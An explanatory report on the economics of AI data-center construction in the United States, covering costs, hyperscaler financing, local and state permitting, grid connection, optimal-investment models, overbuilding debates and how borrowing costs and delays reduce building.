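# Why data-center construction could fall short of its economic level: borrowing costs, public opposition, regulation and delayed AI releases

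## What is being built, who pays for it, and who must approve it?

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Since 2024, a handful of American technology companies have been building them at a pace that depends mainly on the profit they expect from selling computing power and AI services. Four pressures could slow construction. Lenders may charge more interest or refuse to lend, households and customers may object, local and state governments may restrict building, and AI laboratories may hold back finished models because of safety concerns. Forecasters disagree about how much construction these pressures prevent. Most of the evidence comes from the United States in 2025 and 2026.

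### The parts and what they cost

A data center needs land, halls, a high-voltage line and a substation to bring in power, diesel generators and batteries for outages, and a cooling system. The halls hold racks, which are cabinets of servers. In an AI data center, the servers contain accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's graphics processors that perform many of an AI model's calculations at once. According to Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), *Financing the AI Buildout*, a traditional rack draws 5 to 10 kilowatts and a current AI rack draws well over 100. Air cannot cool equipment that dense, so builders increasingly pipe liquid to the chips, and many older data centers cannot take AI equipment without extensive rebuilding.

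The industry measures a data center's size by its electric power, in megawatts (MW) or, for the largest sites, gigawatts (1 GW = 1,000 MW). A quoted figure may mean the total load, which is all the power the site draws, or only the IT load, which is the power its computers draw. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example, a campus with a total load of 200 MW can run 167 MW of computers, or about 1,170 racks. It uses as much electricity in a year as about 170,000 American households.

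That campus costs about $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility around it and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. That is $41 billion per gigawatt of total load, or roughly $49 billion per gigawatt of IT load. Epoch AI's estimates are lower. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, and Epoch AI's newer cost model gives nearly $38 billion for 1 GW of IT load. Part of the gap probably comes from the chips, since Van Nieuwerburgh prices a newer Nvidia rack at about $4 million and Epoch AI prices an older one at a little over $3 million.

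The upfront price hides how quickly the parts lose their value. Epoch AI therefore converts each purchase into a yearly charge that covers both wear and the return the owner requires. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *图解｜建造并运营一座数据中心有多“烧钱”？* (2026), published the breakdown for 1 GW of IT load:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Servers | $5.02 billion |
| Facility | $1.39 billion |
| Network equipment | $1.17 billion |
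| Electricity | $594 million |
| Taxes | $143 million |
| Maintenance | $120 million |
| Staff | $40 million |
| Substations and other utility works | $20 million |
| Land | $13 million |
| Water | $6 million |

Servers and network equipment make up roughly two-thirds of a data center's purchase price but four-fifths of its yearly capital cost, because Epoch AI's model counts 24% of their price as a cost each year, against 13% for the facility. Alphabet also writes off this equipment faster, over six years, compared with seven to 40 for its data centers. Nobody knows yet how long AI chips will stay worth running. If it turns out to be three years, the yearly total in Epoch AI's model rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion; at seven years, it falls to $7 billion. Electricity accounts for only about 7% of the yearly total.

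### Who pays

Most of the money comes from five very large cloud companies, called hyperscalers: Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) added up the companies' capital expenditure, meaning money spent on lasting assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. The five spent $155 billion in 2022, about the same in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. The forecast for 2026 was $755 billion, about 2.4% of American GDP. These totals are worldwide and include spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's retail warehouses.

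Companies' spending guidance has risen since that June paper. At the end of October, Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) counted $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026 from four of the companies, compared with Wachter and Wachter's $690 billion for the same four. Adding Wachter and Wachter's $65 billion for Oracle, which Fitzgerald leaves out, brings the range to $785 billion to $805 billion, in line with Van Nieuwerburgh's projection of more than $800 billion. Spending on that scale exceeds the five firms' combined operating cash flow for the first time, so they now depend partly on outside financing.

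Some of that money comes through developers, who build data centers and lease them out, usually to a hyperscaler on a long contract. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda also own data centers and rent out their computing power. By Wachter and Wachter's count, these four and Elon Musk's xAI spent about $38 billion in 2025, on top of the five-company total. The developers and smaller cloud companies get financing from banks, bond investors and private credit funds (investment funds that lend directly to companies).

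AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic use much of the capacity, but neither had a public credit rating in March 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh explained in a draft from that month that they obtained computing power largely through hyperscalers, which let lenders rely on the hyperscalers' credit. Chipmakers have taken on a similar role by providing backstops, which are promises to cover part of the lenders' loss if the borrower or tenant stops paying. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, a commercial database of more than 5,000 sites, tracks the backstops that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Broadcom provide for smaller clouds and laboratories.

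The company that uses a data center often doesn't own it. Meta sold 80% of Hyperion, its campus of about 2 GW in Louisiana, to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, and kept the rest. Their joint venture borrowed $27 billion toward the cost of around $30 billion, and Meta will rent the campus starting in 2029.

### One project, from farmland to working chips

A hypothetical developer wants to build a campus with a total load of 200 MW on farmland outside a small American town and lease it to a hyperscaler. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the facility and power works would cost $2.6 billion and the tenant's computers another $5.6 billion. The sums for the project's early steps are only illustrative.

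The developer first buys an option, the right to buy the land later at an agreed price, and asks the local utility how much power it can spare. Lawyers at Foley & Lardner recommend settling power supply and local permission early, since many sites lack the power lines to serve a customer this large. At this stage the developer needs only the landowner's approval and has perhaps $2 million at stake.

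The county board must approve the project next. The zoning map reserves the land for farming, so the board must rezone it and may also have to grant a special-use permit. Large campuses typically need approvals of this kind, according to DLA Piper's *Data center development* (2026), and they are discretionary, so the board can consider whether the county wants the project at all. Residents can speak at the hearings and go to court if they lose. Activists in some communities have sued on the ground that local officials skipped required steps. A council can also stop taking applications, as Oklahoma City's did in April 2026 with an emergency moratorium described in Foley & Lardner's *Data Center Development Series*. Some local governments have lost the power to block projects. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) cites a West Virginia law that forbids counties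 and municipalities to limit data centers "in any way".

After a favorable vote, the developer buys the land. Epoch AI's yearly land charge implies a price just under $30 million for a site of this size, if the owner expects a return of about 8%. Including fees and studies, spending on the project has now reached about $35 million, less than 0.5% of its eventual cost.

The diesel generators need an air permit, normally from a state agency acting under the federal Clean Air Act. Generators that run only in emergencies usually count as minor sources, and regulators approve them routinely. Virginia, with more than 660 data centers, had issued 184 such preconstruction permits by November 2025, most of them for backup engines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). Permits are harder to get in regions that already violate air-quality standards,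 where a large set of generators can count as a major source and the developer may have to buy scarce rights to emit. Stanford Law School's *Getting to Yes* warns that air permits often take longer than local approval, and that a developer who buys land and starts work before getting one can badly misjudge the risk.

The campus will probably use the town's water supply, since public systems provide an estimated 97% of the water American data centers use on site. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) explains that many states require a water system to serve customers in its area if it has the capacity, while some let it decline certain uses. A developer that draws from wells or a river instead may need a state or local withdrawal permit. In much of the West it also needs a water right, and in a dry year holders of older rights get their water first. Filling a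 wetland generally requires approval from the US Army Corps of Engineers. All these applications might bring the total to $50 million.

The grid connection can take longest. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) describes how a utility checks whether a new customer would endanger supply in the few hours of the year when demand peaks. If it would, the customer waits for new lines or power plants, which typically take several years longer to build than the data center. State commissions approve the rates the customer will pay, and in some states they also decide where large users may connect. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power in most of the country. In June 2026 it ordered six regional grid operators to examine their rules for large customers, which the law firm McGuireWoods welcomed as progress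 but considered incomplete.

A developer can try to avoid the wait by generating its own electricity. Lawson and colleagues cite an industry count in which such plans cover about a quarter of proposed data center capacity, but by mid-2026 only 2 GW of the announced generation, about 2%, was running. The hypothetical campus stays with the utility and signs contracts for a substation and new lines, which raises its commitments to around $450 million.

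Lenders now decide whether to finance the project. They look mainly at the lease, because the tenant's rent will repay the loan, and they can refuse if the tenant is weak or can leave too soon. Van Nieuwerburgh found that debt often covers 70% to 80% of the cost of buildings and power works, which here means $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion. The developer and its partners put in the rest. The project has cost $2.6 billion by the time contractors have finished the halls and the utility has switched on the power. Building inspectors can still delay the opening, but a council that has already rezoned the land has far less leverage than it had at the hearing.

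The chips come last and more than triple the total cost, to $8.2 billion. No public body votes on them, but the manufacturer may deliver late. Buyers also commit well before delivery, so a tenant may owe money for hardware while the building that will house it still lacks power. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments for equipment, energy and other supplies. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its expected 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies had delivered data-center capacity late.

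### Added cost, added time or a limit

The natural benchmark for data-center construction is the unconstrained optimum, the amount of capacity at which one more unit would just earn back its cost if finance and permission were freely available. The shortfall is the gap between that amount and what companies have built by a given date. The question is how large borrowing costs, public opposition, regulation and delayed AI releases make that gap.

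A pressure can reduce construction by raising its cost, delaying it or limiting what can be built. A higher interest rate would raise the cost of the hypothetical campus, as would a rule requiring it to pay for new power plants. A lawsuit or a long wait for a substation would delay it. A refused rezoning would limit what can be built, as would a lender who won't lend at any interest rate. When a laboratory postpones a model, the main effect is delay, because the revenue that would have paid for the computers arrives later.

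Regulation and public opposition affect a developer's finances only when a board attaches a condition to the project, postpones its vote or rejects the project. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Data Centers and the Limits of Federal Infrastructure Ambition*, makes a similar observation about Texas, where review of a project may lead its sponsor to redesign, defer or abandon it, even after securing land and customers. The effect of a decision also depends on the developer's situation. A one-year moratorium is a delay for a developer who can wait, but it amounts to a refusal for one whose option on the land expires in six months. If the next county has spare power and a willing board, even an outright refusal may mean little more than a second round of fees and a delay of some months.

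## How much construction would pure economics imply?

Estimates of how much AI investment would be optimal without constraints differ widely. Wachter and Wachter work backward from what companies are spending, which implies that about $1.7 trillion of AI capital was worth having by 2027. The research group Epoch AI starts from what AI could eventually produce, and its estimate implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in 2025 alone. Other economists suspect that companies are already building too much.

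### When a company should stop building

Wachter and Wachter treat the AI companies as one sector. Its output depends on its capital K (data centers, chips and other lasting equipment) and its productivity z:

Output = z^(1 − α) × K^α

The exponent α is capital's share of output, assumed to be one-third. At that value, doubling the capital raises output by only about 26%, so each extra dollar of equipment earns less than the one before, until another dollar is no longer worth spending.

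To find that point, suppose a company spends one more dollar on equipment this year. Next year the equipment adds α(z/K)^(1 − α) to output, but it also loses a fraction δ of its value to wear and obsolescence. The company's investors require a yearly return of r. The company should keep building until what it expects to have next year just equals the dollar plus that return:

αΩ(z/K)^(1 − α) + (1 − δ) = 1 + r

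The symbol Ω adjusts for the chance that productivity will jump before the equipment starts work. Rearranging gives:

αΩ(z/K)^(1 − α) = r + δ

The left side is the expected marginal product of capital, or what one more dollar of equipment is expected to earn in a year. The right side is the user cost of capital, or the cost of holding that equipment for a year. Wachter and Wachter assume a required return of 15% and depreciation of 25%, so a dollar of AI capital has to earn 40 cents a year. That standard is demanding compared with Epoch AI's cost model, in which yearly capital charges are only about 20% of the purchase price.

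Solving for K gives the optimal stock of capital, K*:

K* = z × (αΩ / (r + δ))^(1/(1 − α))

The optimum rises in proportion to productivity and falls as the user cost rises.

Ω matters because companies must order equipment before they know how useful next year's AI will be. Wachter and Wachter assume a probability p that productivity will jump within the year. The jump multiplies productivity by e^ξ, where ξ is its size in logarithms. Ω averages the two possible outcomes:

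Ω = (1 − p) + p × e^((1 − α)ξ)

If a jump is impossible, Ω equals 1 and drops out of the formula. If there is a 50% chance that productivity will rise 2.7-fold, Ω is about 1.47 and the optimal stock grows by 78%, from $1.67 trillion to $2.97 trillion. A change in beliefs about future AI can change the optimal stock by more than a trillion dollars, even if earnings from today's AI stay the same.

### What the spending implies

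Nobody can observe z directly, so Wachter and Wachter infer its growth from the companies' behavior. They treat 2022 as a normal year, in which the five hyperscalers' $155 billion of spending only replaced worn-out equipment. At 25% depreciation, that implies an existing stock, K0, of $620 billion. Their total for spending from 2024 through 2027 is $2,452 billion, including their own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027, a year for which no company had issued formal guidance.

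They assume that companies build up to the new optimum in the first year and replace a quarter of the stock in each of the next three:

Total spending = K0 × (δ + e^ξ − 1 + 3δe^ξ)

Putting in the numbers gives e^ξ = 2.69, so the spending breaks even only if the AI sector's productivity has risen about 2.7-fold.

The result depends on assumptions about equipment life and the timing of expansion. With 15% depreciation instead of 25%, the required jump falls to 2.2. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter also considered the case where companies expand mostly late in the period, as the spending data suggest. Less of the money then goes to replacing recently bought equipment, and the required jump rises to between 3.4 and 5.0. Estimates for individual companies range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, which started from a very small base.

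Progress after 2027 is modeled as a separate 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Added GDP by 2030 | AI share of output | AI capital after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | $1.8 trillion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | $4.7 trillion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | $12.8 trillion |

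Wachter and Wachter convert these stocks into 141, 380 and 1,020 GW of capacity at $12.5 billion per gigawatt, without distinguishing IT load from total load. That price looks far too low for a finished data center. At the $41 billion per gigawatt of total load in Van Nieuwerburgh's example, the same money would pay for about 43, 116 and 311 GW.

Many economists would consider even the moderate scenario optimistic. Wachter and Wachter contrast it with an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. If Acemoglu is right, the companies have badly overestimated how much equipment is worth buying.

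Wachter and Wachter's method is limited as a way to measure a shortfall because it assumes that there isn't one. Suppose local governments had blocked a fifth of what the companies wanted to spend between 2024 and 2027. The companies' intended spending would have been $3,065 billion, which corresponds to a 3.3-fold jump in productivity and an optimal stock of about $2.0 trillion. The method would still treat the $2,452 billion that they did spend as optimal. It would therefore estimate a 2.7-fold jump and an optimal stock of $1.7 trillion, missing about $350 billion of equipment that the companies had wanted to own.

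Expensive credit is just as hard to detect. The user cost appears in the formula for the optimum both before and after the jump, so it cancels when Wachter and Wachter compare the two. They get the same 2.7 whether investors require a return of 10% or 25%, as long as the required return stays constant. They also assume that financing adjusts without friction. If lenders had become more cautious during the boom, their caution would appear in the calculation as a smaller gain in productivity.

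In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter agreed that the paper assumes from the outset that companies invest with some kind of optimality in mind. She considers this reasonable because the largest American companies have allocated capital quite successfully over the past 20 years. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* accepts the spending as a good measure of what the companies believe, but cautions that the growth estimates also require assumptions about market power and the odds of further booms.

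### A model that calls for $25 trillion

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) avoids the circularity because it doesn't infer the optimum from observed spending. It is a simulation of how AI could automate work, and users can change its assumptions on a website. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three linked modules:

- The AI development module converts spending on chips, chip factories, data centers and research into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.
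- The automation module converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them.
- The macroeconomic module combines human and digital workers with other capital to produce output, some of which pays for more AI.

In the model, a social planner chooses each year's investment to maximize the present value of people's consumption. Expanding quickly costs extra, and physical limits eventually slow the improvement of chips. Because the planner represents the whole market, the model has no competing companies, lenders or county boards.

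With the default settings, the planner's optimal investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). That is about 65 times the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure that year. The comparison is loose because the $25 trillion also covers chip factories and research, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

The figure is so large because AI that could do every task would capture much of the roughly $50 trillion that workers around the world earn each year. A planner who could bring full automation forward even slightly would give up a great deal of consumption today to do it. Most of the early spending goes into equipment that produces little at first.

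Epoch AI added three optional frictions to see whether they would bring the model closer to reality. The "R&D wedge" assumes that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research and therefore do too little of it. In its documentation, Epoch AI calls its version conservative because it lowers the benefits of research to society as well as to the developer. Another friction assumes that investors see a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. The third assumes that workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

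The R&D wedge alone barely changes initial investment, probably because so much early spending goes into hardware. Adding investor uncertainty cuts initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still around $16 trillion.

Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations for why nobody is investing on this scale. Investors may expect regulation to slow the use of AI, or governments to tax away unusually high profits. They may doubt that AI can cheaply take over physical work, which would require robots, or they may be reluctant to invest in something unprecedented. Potlogea and Ho concede that the model may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. They still count the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm that AI development might cause.

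That conclusion deserves only modest weight, because the default simulation also has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI describes some of the model's predictions as unrealistic and advises against reading the model's output as precise numbers. One reason is that, in the model, software can replace human labor in every task without any additional equipment.

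In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised the model's treatment of technology and recommended publication, but pointed out that what is optimal for a planner may not resemble what a market would produce. The two match only under strong conditions, including complete markets and research that has no side effects on other people. Golub suggested adding taxes, subsidies and other "wedges" that separate real companies' choices from the planner's. He also noted that companies competing for a monopoly might invest more than the planner would.

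GATE therefore describes what might be worth doing if AI can automate nearly everything and someone could direct the whole economy toward that goal. It is little help in predicting how many data centers a profit-seeking company would build next year.

### Why companies expand in steps

A company that believed the optimum was very high still wouldn't try to reach it in one step. Epoch AI, in a separate article that calls the $25 trillion result dubious, gives two reasons: investors don't know what a much larger AI system would earn, and a mistake at that scale would be ruinous. Expanding tenfold and checking the revenue from the resulting products before expanding again is safer than expanding a thousandfold all at once.

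Each step also takes longer than the last. A laboratory can rent a few thousand chips within days, but at larger scales it has to wait for buildings, then power plants and eventually new chip factories. The article gives these rough lead times, meaning the time from planning a project to using the result:

| Main constraint | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
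| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI estimates that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in computing. These delays make investors more cautious, because they have to wait longer for evidence that the previous step paid off. OpenAI had more than $15 billion of computing equipment when the article appeared, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the longer lead times to delay that until about 2035.

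The estimate is rough, and Epoch AI says the true increase in lead times could be much smaller. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. Developers can also apply for permits before they have raised all the money. Spending by the five hyperscalers grew by 69% in 2025 and was on course to roughly double in 2026, so it shows no sign of slowing yet. Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027 implies slower but still very fast growth of 44%.

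Lead times complicate any estimate of the shortfall. If chip factories can't supply enough accelerators before 2029, a company will own less than K* in 2028 even if every lender and county board approves its projects. The unconstrained optimum for a given date has to allow for these lead times. Otherwise, ordinary delays will look like the effect of regulation or scarce credit.

Wachter and Wachter also have trouble explaining the timing of investment. Standard models predict that spending jumps after good news and then tapers off, but AI spending has accelerated. For the years from 2029, they simply assume that companies close a third of the gap to the optimum each year. They leave to later research how chip production and power supply set the pace.

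### The case that companies are building too much

The spending requires Wachter and Wachter's 2.7-fold jump, which managers may be wrong to expect. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers then needed. Investment in that boom peaked at about 1.5% of American GDP, while the five hyperscalers' investment is forecast to reach 2.4% in 2026. The Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US Federal Reserve, warns that AI companies could be left with large debts and assets that aren't worth the investment if demand slows or the technology stops improving.

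How much would they have to earn? *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives a simple payback condition:

Yearly AI revenue ≥ capital expenditure / useful life + operating costs + required return × invested capital

Wachter and Wachter expected $755 billion of spending in 2026. With a four-year life and a 15% return, that one year's spending would meet the condition only if it brought in about $300 billion of revenue in the first full year, before paying for electricity, staff and maintenance. With a six-year life, the figure is about $240 billion.

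In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, the AI sector's whole stock of capital has to earn about $680 billion a year, up from $240 billion before the boom. This is the income left for the equipment's owners after the sector pays its workers, so total sales would have to be much higher. At a user cost of 20%, which is closer to Epoch AI's, the same equipment would need to earn only about $350 billion a year.

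Current revenue is well short of those sums, but it is growing quickly. In March 2026, Microsoft's AI business was bringing in $37 billion a year, 123% more than a year earlier. Microsoft's expected spending for 2026 was $175 billion, which would have to earn $70 billion a year at Wachter and Wachter's user cost. Another year of growth at the same rate would raise its AI revenue to about $82 billion. Customers had signed contracts for future services worth $627 billion with Microsoft, $553 billion with Oracle and $460 billion with Google's cloud business. Those contracts are strong evidence of demand, although they cover more than AI and some of the largest customers are AI laboratories that must find the money to pay.

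Rivalry could lead to overbuilding even if every manager forecasts total demand correctly. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 model by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in which companies race for a prize that only one can win. Each invests as if it had a good chance of winning, and together they spend more than they would if they cooperated. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI models. If a slightly better model earns far more than its rivals, each company spends as much as it can raise, and most lose money. In such a race, a lender who refuses more credit may prevent waste.

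Part of hyperscalers' spending is also defensive, according to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, because a cloud company without enough AI capacity could lose existing customers. Such spending can be sensible for each company and still produce a poor return for all of them, since none gains much revenue if they all build to keep the customers they have.

The standard economic account of such rivalry comes from Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*. In their model, a company pays a fixed set-up cost to enter a market and then competes with the others already there. Some of its sales are new, but it takes the rest from its rivals. The entrant counts all of these sales as a gain, whereas society gains little from a customer switching between similar products. Adding one more company changes society's total surplus by:

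Change in surplus = π + N × (P − c) × (dq/dN)

Here π is the new company's profit, N is the number of companies, P is the price, c is the cost of making one more unit, and dq/dN is the change in each existing company's output, which is negative when the new company takes business from its rivals. Companies keep entering until the latest one earns no profit, so π is zero. If P is above c, the surplus must then be falling, so too many companies have entered.

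The bias can be large. In one of Mankiw and Whinston's examples, seven companies enter a market where three would be best, and 26 enter where eight would be best. The loss to society is proportionally smaller, at 7.8% of the potential surplus in the first case and 3.8% in the second. Customers get more output and lower prices with seven companies than with three, but the industry wastes money by paying the set-up cost seven times instead of three.

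AI has some of the features that produce this result. Set-up costs are high, and each leading laboratory needs a huge cluster of chips to train a model that does much the same work as its rivals' models. But the result depends on new capacity taking sales from existing capacity. When computing power is scarce, a new data center mostly serves customers who would otherwise have gone without it.

Mankiw and Whinston also show that too few companies may enter when products differ, because an entrant that offers something different benefits customers in ways that its own profit doesn't capture. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, later confirmed the tendency toward excess entry under more general conditions, but found too little entry when new competitors lead existing ones to produce more.

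The best direct evidence on AI suggests too little investment. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used weekly sales data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models. The typical leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year, and newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the loss. Zhang and colleagues estimate that business stealing, the revenue a new model takes from rivals, equals only about three-quarters of the benefit that buyers receive without paying for it. Because the unpaid benefit is larger, society would gain from more investment.

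This finding is about AI models rather than data centers. It also relies on a particular model of demand and holds competitors' strategies fixed, and OpenRouter's customers switch suppliers more readily than most. Even so, the finding shows that fierce competition alone doesn't prove overbuilding.

Overbuilding would not necessarily make the investment useless. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that the surplus cables of the 1990s eventually came into use. The halls, substations and power lines of an AI data center could also remain usable until demand catches up, but the chips, which account for most of the cost, would lose much of their value in the meantime.

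Companies can also build too little. Wachter and Wachter mention cautious managers who prefer a quiet life, and companies that hold back capacity to keep prices high. Optimism and rivalry seem more likely to dominate while spending is doubling within a year, but none of the available estimates measures how far they push construction above the private optimum.

### Costs that builders do not pay

The unconstrained optimum counts only what builders pay and earn, but a data center can also affect its neighbors, other electricity users and the climate. If each dollar of capital imposes a yearly cost of x on other people, it is best for society that construction stop where the marginal product equals r + δ + x. A builder who ignores x keeps building until the marginal product falls to r + δ, and so builds more than is efficient.

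*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific region together host over 90% of the leading companies' projected AI computing capacity, and that new sites are clustered within these regions. A cluster can require new power lines and power plants. If the utility spreads their cost across all its customers, the data centers pay only part of the cost of infrastructure built to serve them.

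In the model in *AI for AI* (2026), data centers buy electricity from the same market as other consumers, so their growing demand raises the price for everyone. New power plants bring the price down again, but their owners stop adding capacity once the lower price reduces their existing plants' earnings too much. The higher price transfers money from households to power companies. That may be unfair, but it doesn't in itself mean that companies are building too many data centers. The efficiency problem arises when a data center pays less than the extra cost of serving it.

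Pollution is a more standard case, since it harms people who neither buy nor sell the power. *Power Couple?* (2026) models how AI developers respond to energy costs. In its model, a dominant developer has stronger reasons to expand even if its electricity is carbon-intensive, while competition makes developers more sensitive to energy costs. When the AI market is large enough, however, expected sales largely determine how far developers expand.

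A charge equal to x would give builders a reason to stop at the efficient level. Construction would fall, and society would be better off. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes a related approach in Ireland, where the utility regulator requires contributions in kind. New data centers must provide generation or storage to match their demand, along with additional renewable supply.

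Charges of this kind probably wouldn't stop most projects. Electricity is such a small part of the yearly cost in Epoch AI's model that doubling a data center's electricity bill would raise the total by only about 7%. That would reduce the optimal stock by roughly a tenth if Wachter and Wachter's formula applied to the whole cost.

Data centers can also bring benefits that their builders don't capture, such as cheaper services for customers and discoveries that other companies can copy. Those benefits raise the efficient level of construction. In the review for Epoch AI, Golub weighed them against harms to others, including political instability and the loss of control over weapons and biological hazards. He thought it was far from obvious that the market provides too little AI research.

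Because the overall balance of costs and benefits is uncertain, building less than the private optimum isn't necessarily a loss to society. It depends on which projects are dropped. A county that makes developers pay for the substations and power lines their campuses need can discourage wasteful projects while still allowing those that are worth their full cost, whereas a ban on data centers stops both.

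## How do a higher cost, a delay and a refusal each reduce investment?

A company that is free to build stops when another dollar of equipment would earn only enough to cover its user cost, which is the required return plus depreciation. Higher costs, delays and refusals each act differently, either changing that stopping point or keeping the company from reaching it. To show the size of each effect, this section uses a hypothetical company that requires a return of 10% a year. Its chips lose 25% of their value each year, its buildings and power infrastructure lose 5%, and capital's share of its output is one-third.

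Each dollar spent on chips has to earn 35 cents a year, and each dollar spent on buildings has to earn 15 cents. A campus with two-thirds of its cost in chips has to earn 28.3 cents per dollar. These figures are based on a lower required return than the 15% that Wachter and Wachter usually assume.

When the user cost changes and nothing else does, the optimal stock of capital changes like this:

New optimum / old optimum = (old user cost / new user cost)^1.5

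The exponent is 1/(1 − α), where α is capital's share. If that share were one-half, the exponent would be 2 and companies would respond more strongly to every added cost.

### A higher cost

Suppose the required return rises by one percentage point, from 10% to 11%:

| Type of capital | Old user cost | New user cost | Change in optimal stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 35 cents | 36 cents | −4.1% |
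| Buildings and power works | 15 cents | 16 cents | −9.2% |
| Whole campus | 28.3 cents | 29.3 cents | −5.1% |

Investment in chips responds less to interest rates than investment in buildings does, because chips lose value quickly and depreciation makes up most of their yearly cost. The owner has to recover 25 cents a year in lost value on each dollar of chips whatever the interest rate, so paying investors one more cent raises the yearly cost by only 3%. For a building, the same cent raises it by almost 7%.

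This may help explain why AI spending has grown so fast while interest rates were high. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports that high rates have held back housing and other construction in the United States, even as investment in computing equipment has jumped. Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell gave a different reason in October 2025. He doubted that data-center spending is "especially interest-sensitive", because companies base it on long-run expectations of higher productivity (Fortune, 2025).

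Both explanations are probably right, but expectations matter more. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the required return would have to rise from 15% to about 34% to cancel the effect of a 50% chance of another jump in productivity.

Companies are also slow to change their discount rate, or hurdle rate, which is the return managers must expect from a project before they approve it. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, collected about 7,000 of companies' statements about their discount rates or cost of capital from calls with analysts. Hurdle rates hardly moved within two years of a change in the cost of capital, but over more than five years they reflected most of the change. When companies raised their hurdle rates, they invested less the following year, by about as much as standard theory predicts.

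The r in the formula is therefore the hurdle rate, which may stay at 10% for years after borrowing has become more expensive. An unchanged hurdle rate protects investment only while a company can still raise the money. A developer that borrows most of a project's cost may also be less able to ignore its lenders than a large company with plenty of cash.

Governments and suppliers can also raise the user cost by making equipment more expensive. If chips cost 10% more, the optimal number of campuses falls by about 11%. If buildings and power works cost 10% more, it falls by less than 3%, because they account for under a fifth of a campus's yearly capital cost. A county that requires thicker walls or quieter cooling may therefore annoy developers but have little effect on how much gets built.

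### A delay

A delay is expensive because chips lose value even while they sit in boxes. Newer chips come out in the meantime, so the data center's owner cannot charge as much for the same work once the old ones start running. Investors still expect a return on their money during the delay.

Suppose that a company buys equipment today but can't use it until a time D has passed, measured in years. Depreciation and discounting together shrink the present value of its future earnings by a factor of e^(−(r + δ)D). To break even, the equipment has to earn correspondingly more once it is running:

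Required marginal product = (r + δ) × e^((r + δ)D)

If chips sit idle for six months, each dollar spent on them must earn 41.7 cents a year instead of 35 cents, and the optimal stock of chips falls by 23%. A rise of 6.7 percentage points in the required return would have the same effect.

A company can avoid most of the loss from a delay by ordering the chips only when the site is ready. A six-month delay reduces the optimal number of campuses by 21% if the whole campus, including its chips, stands idle, but by 2% if only the buildings and power works do. These losses apply to the first set of chips, since later replacements are installed in a building that is already operating.

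The timing of a delay therefore matters at least as much as its length. For the hypothetical 200 MW campus on farmland, a six-month wait would destroy the following amounts of value, assuming the developer has paid in full for everything it has committed to:

| Stage at which the project stops | Spent so far | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Land bought | $35 million | $1.7 million |
| Permit applications made | $50 million | $2.4 million |
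| Grid contracts signed | $450 million | $22 million |
| Halls finished | $2.6 billion | $190 million |
| Chips delivered | $8.2 billion | $1.1 billion |

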